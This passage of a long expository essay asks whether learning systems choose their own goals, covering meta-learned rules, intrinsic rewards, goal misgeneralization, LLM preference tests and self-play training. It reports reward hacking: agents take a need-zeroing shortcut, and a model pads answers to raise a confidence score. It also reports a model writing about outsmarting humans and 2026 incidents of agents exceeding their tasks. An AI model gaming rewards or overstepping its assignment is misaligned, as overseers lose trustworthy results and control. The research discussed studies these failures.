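| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The rule clearly learned something from random games, since it improved on all six. It still scores below DQN on all six, and one discovery run isn't enough to tell whether more training would close the gap. Disco103 beats DQN on only two of the six. This suggests that Disco103's superiority depends on the setting, though it isn't a fair test of DeepMind's claims, because these agents were small networks that took the game's memory as input instead of its screen image.

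Human judgement also influenced the choice of random games. Gaspard kept only those on which a version of DQN, a human-designed algorithm, learned to beat simple fixed patterns of action.

### Where rewards come from

In DiscoRL the reward itself stays fixed. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the reward as the thing to search for. They separate it from fitness, which judges an agent's whole life. Given an agent A, a set R of possible reward functions and a range of environments E, the optimal reward is

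r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E[F(h)]

where h is the history of agent A learning in an environment with reward r, and F is the fitness of that history.

Their main example is an agent in a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Every moment at which the agent isn't hungry adds one to its fitness, while water adds nothing. But a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps under each. The best one was

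| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus gets 0.04 more reward when it isn't thirsty, although the fitness function doesn't include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal. When it was too large, the agents kept drinking and ate too little.

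In a second experiment, food came in boxes. In one condition there was no food for the first half of the agent's life, and the best reward function still rewarded the agent for opening boxes. This would look like play to an observer, but it meant the agent had already learned how to get the food by the time it appeared.

The reason is the same as for the 6 in the toy example. The learning method in these experiments would eventually find the best behaviour from a reward given only for eating. But an agent with a limited lifetime benefits from an earlier hint, so a good reward depends on the learner as well as the goal.

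Exhaustive search is impractical for larger problems. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) replaced it with a gradient method. The agent learns from the sum of the task reward and a learned "intrinsic" reward, while a second update adjusts the intrinsic reward with the sole objective of increasing the task reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extended this objective to cover the agent's entire lifetime.

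A search, rather than a designer, selected the thirst penalty from thousands of alternatives. But the search happened outside the agent, which received its reward ready-made, just as it would have from an engineer. The choice of objective can therefore be credited to the search and the agents together, but not to the agent alone.

A search also has no reason to protect against anything its criterion doesn't cover. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards based on four artificial needs, which an agent relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door or box. The reward at each step is the fall in the total drive

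V(h) = Σ wₖhₖ²

in which hₖ is the level of a need, between 0 and 1, and wₖ is its weight. The search set the weights, how much each event relieves a need and how fast the need returns. On a task left out of the search, the selected reward helped agents more than a standard novelty bonus did. Even so, only 4 of 20 agents solved that task reliably, while all 20 did with a hand-designed reward that singled out keys and locked doors.

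Metoyer then added a free action that set all the needs to zero, which gave agents the reward for eliminating the whole drive at once. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with no extra reward. The shortcut hadn't existed during the search, so rewards that were vulnerable to it hadn't been scored lower.

### Rewards written by language models

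Engineers can also have a language model propose the reward. In Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 received the code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of the task, and wrote reward functions as short programs. The system trained a robot controller with each one, reported the results to GPT-4 and asked for improvements. The rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. But people had written a separate measure of success for each task, and the system used it to choose which programs to keep. REvolve, a 2024 successor, used people's judgements of the behaviour instead, for tasks that are hard to score, such as driving well.

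Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, extended REvolve from rewards to entire learning rules. The language model rewrites one component of a rule or combines two rules, and each candidate then trains agents in five standard environments. Its fitness is

F(f) = (1/5) Σ (Mᵢ − Lᵢ)/(Uᵢ − Lᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the best score reached in environment i, and Lᵢ and Uᵢ are reference scores that put all five on one scale. After ten generations, the best rules from GPT-5.2 had a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 and those from Claude 4.5 Opus 0.37 to 0.47. After further tuning, the discovered algorithms were competitive with standard ones.

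Sygkounas and colleagues banned value bootstrapping and other textbook mechanisms to see whether new kinds of rule would emerge. The ban pushes the search away from known answers, but it is another human decision about what counts as interesting. Language models are also trained on textbooks, so their proposals start from human ideas, whereas DiscoRL's meta-network starts out random.

### A controller for learning itself

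The meta-controller that Dupoux and colleagues propose would take over a different part of the engineers' work. They call it System M. It would not process images or movements itself. It would monitor a few summary signals and, depending on these, connect or disconnect the parts of the system that learn by observing, learn by acting and store memories. Formally it is a policy

π(aᵐ | sᵐ)

that selects a "meta-action" aᵐ for each internal state sᵐ. The signals could be prediction errors and uncertainty, built-in alarms such as a rapidly approaching object, or bodily states such as low energy. If a robot's predictions about a new toy kept failing, for example, System M might switch it from watching to handling the toy, and later replay the stored experience while the cameras and motors were off.

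Isolated pieces of this exist. In prioritized experience replay, for instance, a program revisits past experiences more often if its predictions about them were badly wrong. Dupoux and colleagues want System M's policy to be hardwired as a fixed table of when to explore, plan and act. They concede that this may seem extreme, given that people pick up new ways of learning at school, but argue that a fixed controller could support such learning. An outer loop modelled on evolution would determine this table and the starting state of the other parts. The system would then control its own learning by a standard it had not selected and could not revise.

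### The regress argument

This pattern suggests a general argument. Unless a system selects between criteria by chance, it has to compare them using a further criterion. If it selected that criterion too, it needed yet another to do so. No actual system contains an endless series of criteria, so the series must end with one that the system did not select.

One way out would be a system with no outermost criterion, only several standards that can each be revised in light of the others. A person may give up an ambition for the sake of a friendship and later end the friendship over a principle. This probably describes human deliberation better than a hierarchy with one criterion at the top. But something still determines which standard prevails in a conflict, and the person did not choose all of that either. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that even a system with no single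 top criterion always depends on something it did not choose.

A natural reply is that humans don't choose their initial motivations either, such as a liking for sugar or a fear of heights. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that in AI the engineer provides the reward function, while theories of animal learning ultimately trace motivation back to evolution. On this reasoning, being given a starting point doesn't rule out choosing one's own objectives, just as inheriting a nervous system doesn't make a child's learning someone else's.

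The reply succeeds against anyone who uses the regress to distinguish machines from people. The regress establishes that no learner can be completely self-determining, so complete self-determination is no use as a test. The regress also doesn't rule out the selection of new objectives at lower levels. A search whose fitness function rewards only eating can still select an objective that includes thirst.

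But the reply doesn't show that current systems have as much latitude as people. Organisms that leave more descendants become more common, and no one checks whether their motives serve reproduction. People use contraception, for instance, and natural selection can't adjust their desires within their lifetime in response. Engineers, however, do inspect trained systems and change the reward when the behaviour is unwelcome. A person also keeps revising their aims for decades, whereas the parameters of a released Disco103 are frozen.

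The two kinds of outer criterion also differ in how wide a range of objectives they allow. Reproductive success is compatible with an enormous variety of human aims. A game score is narrower, though the unnamed predictions show that it doesn't determine everything. People and learned systems can therefore be usefully compared by how tightly the outer criterion constrains their objectives and whether they can revise those objectives as they learn. People have much more freedom on both counts than the systems described so far, but these are differences of degree, and the regress gives no reason to think they are permanent.

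### Goals that nobody selected

A system can also end up with a goal that neither its designers nor any search chose. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past obstacles and enemies, and receives a reward for reaching a coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skilfully as before. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

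The reward was correct, since it had always been for getting the coin. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. The training data couldn't distinguish these goals, just as pictures of a disc couldn't distinguish position and size from mixtures of the two, so the network's inductive bias determined which goal it learned. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made the failure less common.

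Also in 2022, Shah and colleagues described more cases of the same effect, including an agent that had learned by following an expert partner and kept following when the partner led it astray. In 2023, Mini and colleagues examined the inside of one of the networks from Langosco's study, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. They found that the network tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly redirect it by altering a few internal values. This suggests that such a network can have several tendencies that conflict once the training conditions no longer hold, rather than a single wrong goal.

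In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reproduced goal misgeneralization in grid worlds and compared two training objectives. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so rare levels in which the intended and unintended goals require different behaviour have little effect. Their alternative concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so these levels influence training even if they are rare. This made the agents more robust, though not completely, and it requires a person or program to generate such levels.

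An agent that runs past the coin departs from the intended objective, but that does not mean it chose its own. Training never separated the coin from the end of the level, so nothing in the process compared them as goals. Training selected parameter values, the first of the four levels, and its criterion was always the coin. To choose on the third level, the system would need more than one standard available, and its own processing would have to settle on one. In Metoyer's experiment, too, the agents needed no goal of their own to take the shortcut, because it earned exactly the reward specified by the formula.

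By contrast, the search that produced the thirst penalty selected a new objective while still following the fitness function exactly. Whether a system behaves as expected is therefore poor evidence about whether it chose its own objective. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their agents went well beyond their assigned tasks. To learn whether an agent had chosen an objective in such a case, investigators would need more than a list of its actions. They would have to find out what alternatives it represented and how it came to prefer one.

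### Do language models have preferences?

Language models can at least compare goals when somebody asks them to. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues presented models with pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered species, and had them pick the one they preferred. They then tried to explain all the answers with a single scale. Each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and the probability that the model picks x over y is

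P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²) )

where Φ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If x has a utility of 1.0, y has 0.5 and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

The scale fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The larger models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Some models had preferences that no developer would have asked for. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

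Agreement with a scale is a weak requirement, however, and the method forces a model to choose even when it may have no preference. Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. A model that always picked the first option would score 50% and count as indifferent. This removes the order bias from the result, but it treats sensitivity to order as if the model had judged the options equal.

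Later that year, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences such tests measure vary a good deal with the format of the questions. When they re-examined the choices between lives in different countries, the results changed if the model could also answer that it had no preference. Gu and colleagues likewise reported that a minor change to a prompt could often reverse a model's choice.

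These findings don't rule out that models have some stable preferences, and people's survey answers also depend on the wording. But a system can hardly judge anything else by a ranking that changes with the layout of the question. Even when a preference is stable, the fitted utilities don't show whether it came from the text that people wrote, from the answers that human raters rewarded, or from something that neither group intended.

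## Systems that set their own goals and training tasks

Some learned systems already invent their own goals and exercises and get better by practising them. They choose the problem to work on, which is the fourth of the four levels. DiscoRL never did this because its games and scores were given to it. But people decided what makes an exercise worth practising, and usually also supplied the procedure that checks the answers. Systems that check their own answers have usually improved for a while and then stalled or got worse.

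### Rewarding surprise, then progress

A simple way to make an agent explore without a task is to reward it for surprise. The agent predicts its next observation, and its reward is the size of the error:

r_t = ‖x_{t+1} − x̂_{t+1}‖²

where x_{t+1} is the observation and x̂_{t+1} the prediction. As predictions about one place improve, the reward there dries up and the agent moves on. Jürgen Schmidhuber described curious agents of this kind in 1991. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained one that got through about a third of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game.

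Rewarding an agent for prediction error causes trouble when its surroundings contain noise, because noise stays unpredictable. If an agent watches coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is always 0.5, and the squared error stays at 0.25. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Agents with a curiosity reward then took far longer to learn the way to the goal. Pathak's agent had some protection because it predicted a learned code that kept mainly what its own actions could affect. That code filters out leaves blowing in the wind, but not a television whose channel the agent can change.

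The usual repair is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the error has fallen:

LP_t = ē_{t−τ} − ē_t

Here ē_t is the agent's recent average error at some activity, and ē_{t−τ} is the same average τ steps earlier. Three activities with made-up numbers show the difference:

| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching coin tosses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
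| Watching a clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handling a new toy | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

An agent rewarded for surprise will keep watching coin tosses because it can never predict them. Rewarding it for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions, leads it to pick up a toy whose behavior it can learn to predict. In 2007, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner rewarded a robot dog for learning progress on a baby's play mat. Over several hours it moved from simple activities to more complicated ones, such as biting one toy and hitting another. The designers had not programmed this order, but they had chosen the robot's sensors, its movements and the formula for measuring progress.

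### Goals drawn from a learned space

Curiosity directs an agent's exploration but doesn't give it a goal to achieve. Autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") set their own goals and practise reaching them. In a 2022 survey of this work, Colas and colleagues describe a goal as a code z_g that stands for it, paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The agent then learns a single policy that takes the goal as an extra input.

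In RIG, a 2018 system by Nair and colleagues, an encoder first learns to compress camera images. The program draws a random code from the space the encoder has learned, and a robot arm practises making the camera image match it. The reward is

R = −‖f(x) − z_g‖

where f(x) is the code of the current image. Nobody writes a list of goals, but the encoder's representation limits which goals are possible. If f ignores colour, the arm can't set itself the goal of putting the red block on the left and the blue one on the right. The engineers also decided that a goal is an image to be matched, which rules out goals such as keeping something moving.

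Goals described in language can be more abstract. In MAGELLAN, a 2025 system by Gaven and colleagues, a language model learns to estimate how likely it is to achieve each goal now and how likely it was earlier, and practises the goals where the difference is largest. Because it generalises between goals with similar descriptions, it doesn't have to try each one many times, which matters when there are thousands of goals and many are impossible. The designers still supplied the set of goals it chose from.

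Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, object that all these motives concern the environment, so the agent's representations improve only as far as that helps it to explore or control its current surroundings. They suggest that an agent should instead maximise its control over its own knowledge. They assume that it keeps a library Z of reusable programs and can apply a sequence of edits ω, such as combining two programs or generalising one. The library's "representational empowerment" is

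RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z)

where Z′ is the edited library and I is mutual information, which measures how much the edits determine the result. The maximum is over ways of choosing the edits. If four edits lead reliably to four different libraries, the value is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four lead to the same library, or if every edit has the same random outcome, the value is zero.

This proposal comes closer than the others to a system that selects its representations for their own qualities. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a program that learns melodies but report no experiments. A library could also be easy to rearrange in ways that are never useful, so they admit a new program only after it has helped with a task. The designer would have to supply the tasks, the permitted edits and the formula.

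### Exercises with an answer key

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both set and solve its exercises. Each exercise comes from a triple of a short program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). The model practises three kinds of reasoning: working out the output from the program and input, finding an input that gives a stated output, and writing a program that fits several examples. The procedure goes as follows:

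1. The model sees some of its earlier exercises and proposes a different one.
2. A code executor runs the proposed program. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The model tries to solve the exercise several times, and the executor checks the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

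r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

If the solver attempts each exercise eight times, success rates of 0, 1/8, 1/2 and 1 give rewards of 0, 0.875, 0.5 and 0. The reward is therefore highest for exercises that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Badly formatted responses incur separate penalties.

That leaves an opening for something much like the noisy television. Imagine a program that scrambles a number in a thousand steps and returns one of eight values. The solver can't follow the steps, so it guesses and is right one time in eight. Over eight attempts, the proposer can expect a reward of

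1 − (7/8)⁸ − 1/8 ≈ 0.53

because it gets nothing when all eight guesses fail. An exercise that the solver can really do half the time earns about 0.50. The check for random outputs doesn't catch the scrambling program, which always returns the same value for the same input. This is a weakness of the formula on paper, and the proposed exercises that the team describes look sensible, such as dynamic programming and finding the area of a triangle.

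The team tested the trained models on nine coding and mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The best earlier 7B model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although all the exercises were programs.

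"Zero data" refers only to the exercises. The starting models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, and the gains depended on that training. The Coder version of the 7B model began with a lower mathematics score than the general version (23.9 against 27.5) and finished slightly ahead. Also in 2025, Shao and colleagues found that a mathematics model from the same Qwen family improved by about 21 points on a standard test with random rewards and about 29 with correct ones. Llama models showed no such effect. Training may therefore improve Qwen models partly by bringing out skills they already have, whatever the exercises. The Llama model gained only 3.2 points from its own exercises, and 4.5 from a set of human-made ones.

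Learning to choose exercises also contributed only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained, since the 7B model still reached 45.4 when the team trained the solver but not the proposer. Restricting the exercises to predicting outputs lowered the score by 3.5 points. Having all three kinds of exercise, which people had chosen, thus mattered more than training the model to propose better exercises.

The Llama model once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend oversight. Oversight is a reasonable precaution, but a sentence in a chain of reasoning is weak evidence of a goal unless it affects what the model does, such as which exercises it proposes.

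### Learning from programs found by search

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) also removed the pretrained model. Two transformers, a generator and a learner, start from random parameters. The generator writes programs in a language with eight basic instructions and ten built-in shortcuts, and a simulated machine runs them. The learner has to predict the output byte by byte. The language can in principle express any computable process, and every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error.

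The team first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. This is curiosity again, with the same flaw, because a program can make its output as unpredictable as it likes by copying in random bytes. They settled on

r = |∇L(y; θ_now) · P(θ_then − θ_now)|

where L is the learner's loss on the output y, θ_now holds its current parameters, θ_then holds those from halfway through the training so far, and P rescales each parameter. The team explains the formula as a test of whether learning from y would continue the direction in which the learner has been moving. It is also closely related to learning progress. For small changes, a gradient multiplied by a change in the parameters gives the change in the loss, so without P and the absolute value the reward would be roughly

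L(y; θ_then) − L(y; θ_now)

which is how much better the learner has become at predicting y. Half a training run is not a small change, so the match is loose. The absolute value also rewards outputs on which the learner has got worse.

The generator found some recognisable mathematics, including a program for the Fibonacci numbers (as remainders after division by 256) by round 512. Random sampling would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to find that program. The learner could pick up simple tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples in its input. When adding two numbers, it got the lower four binary digits right after about four examples and the upper four after about eight.

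Although the learner trained only on these outputs, its predictions of web text, photographs, speech, melodies and DNA improved steadily with the amount of computation C. The loss followed

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

where E is a floor that more computation cannot lower. Random programs from the same language gave much slower progress, so it mattered that the generator learned where to search. Sentences from hand-designed grammars were better preparation for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

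The exponent α was similar to published values for training directly on natural data, but the predictions were not necessarily as good, because the floor E is higher for a learner that has never seen any English. Progress is also slow. For web text, α was 0.123, so halving the removable part of the loss takes about 280 times as much computation. Self-play is more practical as a head start for training on natural data. A network that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of natural sound to finish learning, compared with 496 million from a random start. This comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play, and the difference in final loss was small.

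Cowsik and colleagues distinguish "universal" structure, such as repetition and nesting, from "contingent" information about a particular world. Self-play can supply universal structure but not contingent facts, such as Paris being in France, which no program search would discover.

All the networks had under 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger ones. The team did not use natural data to update any parameters, but they did use the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The generator had an unusually open space to search, but the team decided what to reward it for, after trying several rewards at small scale.

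### A model that writes its own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a person supplies the subject and the model decides how to study it. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model trains on this text and then answers questions without seeing the passage. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write text that is good to train on.

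With these notes, the model answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. The notes also worked better than ones written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model chose training settings and ways to create more examples, such as rotating or flipping the existing ones. Of its choices, 72.5% led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. This test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the figures represent 29 and 8 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with a good configuration.

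People wrote the instruction to write implications, the list of available tools, and the questions and answers that determined the reward. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own instructions for making notes. This moves the choice from the first level to the second, because the model now chooses the format of its notes as well as their content. Its best version peaked at 45.1%, while the best human instruction, to rewrite the passage in several ways, reached 50.3%. The model's version did beat the human instruction to list implications, so the model could improve on a mediocre human choice.

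The model's instructions soon became very similar. A record of the best and worst earlier attempts helped for a while, but could also make the instructions converge faster. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the search may need an explicit reward for novelty, which would be another criterion set by a designer.

### Marking its own answers

A code executor or a human answer key gives a verdict that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. Most questions have no such verifier. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in August 2025, uses a vote instead. A "challenger" invents questions, a "solver" answers each one several times, and the most common answer serves as the correct one. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger earns

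r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree and 0 when all of them do.

A majority vote can help because independent errors tend to cancel. If there are two plausible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, and training on it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. R-Zero rewards its challenger most for questions that split the solver's answers evenly, where the vote is least reliable.

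Intuitor, another 2025 method, replaces the vote with confidence. It rewards a model for being confident in each token it writes, and it improved mathematical reasoning about as much as training with correct answers did. When a fixed copy of the model measured confidence, however, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an easy, already solved problem to its answer. Zhang and colleagues compared several such internal signals that year. Models improved early on but fell below their starting level with more training, and models that had already had instruction training gained little. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on majority votes, its early gains rivalled those from training on correct answers, but its performance then suddenly collapsed and it gave the same answer to every question.

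That collapse corresponds to the constant encoder. If every attempt gives the same answer, the vote is unanimous and the model gets the maximum reward, whatever the question.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) tracked how R-Zero's questions changed during training. A measure of their variety, based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later rose, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more word pairs. The questions also became harder, largely because they were longer, so the challenger earned more reward by writing long questions.

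Their remedy, R-Few, uses a small number of human-made examples, between 1% and 5% of a collection of 232,000. The challenger sees up to five of them when it writes a question, and the solver trains on both human and invented questions of middling difficulty. The table gives averages over nine tests of reasoning:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
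| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Few, 1% human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Full human collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With R-Few, the variety and length of the questions stayed stable. Examples from a given subject tended to help most in that subject. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets developers control where the model improves. It also means that a few thousand human questions largely determined the direction of training, though the model wrote many of the questions itself.

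They say that Absolute Zero often stalls early too. This is plausible, since an executor can check answers but can't ensure that the exercises are varied. But Zhao and colleagues found that their 7B and 14B models were still improving on related tasks after 200 steps.

Other evidence on whether self-marking must fail is mixed. In *AERO* (2026), the majority answer was right only 35% of the time by the last of five rounds, because the invented questions had become harder. A procedure in which the model corrects its own answers was considerably more accurate, but its accuracy also fell. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports that the accuracy of self-assigned answers rose over three rounds. Its questions came from an existing set, so the model couldn't drift towards strange questions of its own. In *MM-Zero* (2026), where the system also draws the pictures for its visual questions,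 average accuracy was still rising after five rounds. Five rounds may be too few for the decline to appear, but R-Zero has stalled sooner.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also trains the judge. A judge trained on examples it scored itself would reinforce its own biases, so *J-Zero* uses pairs of answers in which the better one should be known from how the model produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one written in one go.

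The first assumption matched the judgments of an independent model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 88% of cases at the start and about 66% later. The second matched in only 21% of cases in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, after which the rate rose to between 70% and 80%. Early in training, the judge was therefore learning from many pairs in the wrong order, and the first kind of pair had to make up for this.

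R-Zero peaked in the second round of this comparison, while J-Zero kept improving through all ten. With the 4B model, J-Zero scored 54.4 on questions with checkable answers and R-Zero scored 49.6. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, J-Zero scored 20.8 and R-Zero scored 12.7. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge stayed close to the full version for about three rounds and then levelled off, which is good evidence that updating the judge prolongs the improvement.

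But the judge started as an existing reward model, already trained to predict which answers people prefer. Even with this judge frozen, the system scored 52.7 on the checkable questions, about two-thirds of the way from R-Zero's score to J-Zero's. Chu and colleagues also stopped each run when its benchmark scores began to fall and kept the last version before the drop. The benchmarks were therefore an outside criterion for when to stop, as the human-drawn outlines were for DINOv3.

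### Novelty and interestingness

A reliable judge of answers still leaves open which questions are worth asking. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, drops the goal altogether and rewards whatever is different. A behaviour b scores its average distance from the k most similar behaviours found so far:

ρ(b) = (1/k) Σ ‖b − bᵢ‖

In their best-known experiment, evolved controllers had to steer a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends near the exit. Selecting controllers for closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck behind walls near it. Selecting for novelty succeeded in 39 of 40, although nothing rewarded reaching the exit.

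The designers, however, described each behaviour by the robot's final position. Describing it by the number of turns would have produced a different search. In an enclosed maze, a search that keeps reaching new positions will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could reach endless new positions outside, and novelty search rarely found the exit.

Learning progress has a similar weakness. It avoids noise, but it can keep an agent practising endless learnable variations of the same dull task. OMNI, a 2023 system by Zhang and colleagues, therefore also used a language model to identify interesting tasks. Its successor OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues in 2024, also uses language models to create the tasks. One model call describes a new task for a simulated robot, such as an obstacle course or a ball game, and another writes the code for the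 world, the reward and the test of success. A third call compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. A robot controller then trains on the accepted task, and the result goes into the archive to guide later proposals.

This gives the system far more freedom than a distance formula does. No engineer wrote the tasks or their rewards, and the judgement of what is interesting can reflect features that nobody thought to measure. But people supplied the simulator, the robot's body, the first examples and the prompts, and the sense of what is interesting comes from human writing. The designers acknowledge this in the first part of the name, which stands for "models of human notions of interestingness".

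Selecting training tasks by a taste learned from people probably helps when people want useful skills, but it could also exclude discoveries that seem pointless at first. AlphaZero found a bishop detour that looked odd even to a grandmaster. A model trained on human commentary to judge tasks might well have rejected an exercise that taught this maneuver.

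## Whether systems can reframe the problems they are given

Some systems invent their own exercises, but most start from a problem someone else has formulated. A formulation sets out the possible states, the moves between them and the goal, and solving the problem means finding moves that reach the goal. Reframing replaces the formulation, which can turn an impractically long search into a short chain of reasoning. AI systems can now reframe problems using ideas that people already have. There is much less evidence that they can invent a new kind of formulation, and people still decide which problems are worth solving.

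### Thirty-one dominoes

A checkerboard has 64 squares, 32 of each colour. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares leaves 62. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover them? The philosopher Max Black published this puzzle in 1946, and it is Roitblat's main example of a problem that takes insight.

In the obvious formulation, a state is a partly covered board, a move places a domino and the goal is a full cover. A computer can try every arrangement, but the work grows very quickly with the size of the board. An intact 8-by-8 board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways, and an intact 10-by-10 board in 258,584,046,368. If the search finds no full cover, that result applies only to the board searched.

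The better formulation is to count the squares of each colour, without considering where the dominoes go. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. No arrangement can therefore cover the board, and the proof is just as short for a board with a million squares.

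Shmuel Winograd found a proof that counts dominoes instead of using colour. The top row has seven squares left, and the dominoes lying flat in it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of upright dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of squares in the second row, so an odd number of upright dominoes must also extend into the third, and so on down the board. These seven odd numbers add up to an odd number of upright dominoes. The same argument applied to the columns gives an odd number of flat ones. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

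The colour argument can prove that a cover is impossible, but not that one exists. If someone removes both neighbours of one corner and two squares of the other colour elsewhere, the colours balance, but no domino can cover the corner. Computers can settle all such boards quickly if a programmer treats the puzzle as a matching problem, in which every square must be paired with an adjacent one. A person has to supply this third formulation too.

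### Crossing the river with fewer states

Amarel (1968), in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, showed in detail how much a problem's formulation can affect how hard it is to solve. In his example, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank or in the boat, the cannibals eat the missionaries. Amarel reformulated the puzzle five times, each time making it easier to solve.

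The first formal version gives everyone a name and has people board the boat one at a time. With at most two people aboard, there are 992 possible states. Treating a whole crossing as one move removes the states in which someone is sitting in the boat, and 128 remain. But it makes no difference which missionary is where. The next version keeps only three numbers, the missionaries on the left bank, the cannibals on the left bank and a 1 or 0 for whether the boat is there. With N of each kind of person there are

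2(N + 1)²

states, or 32 when N is 3.

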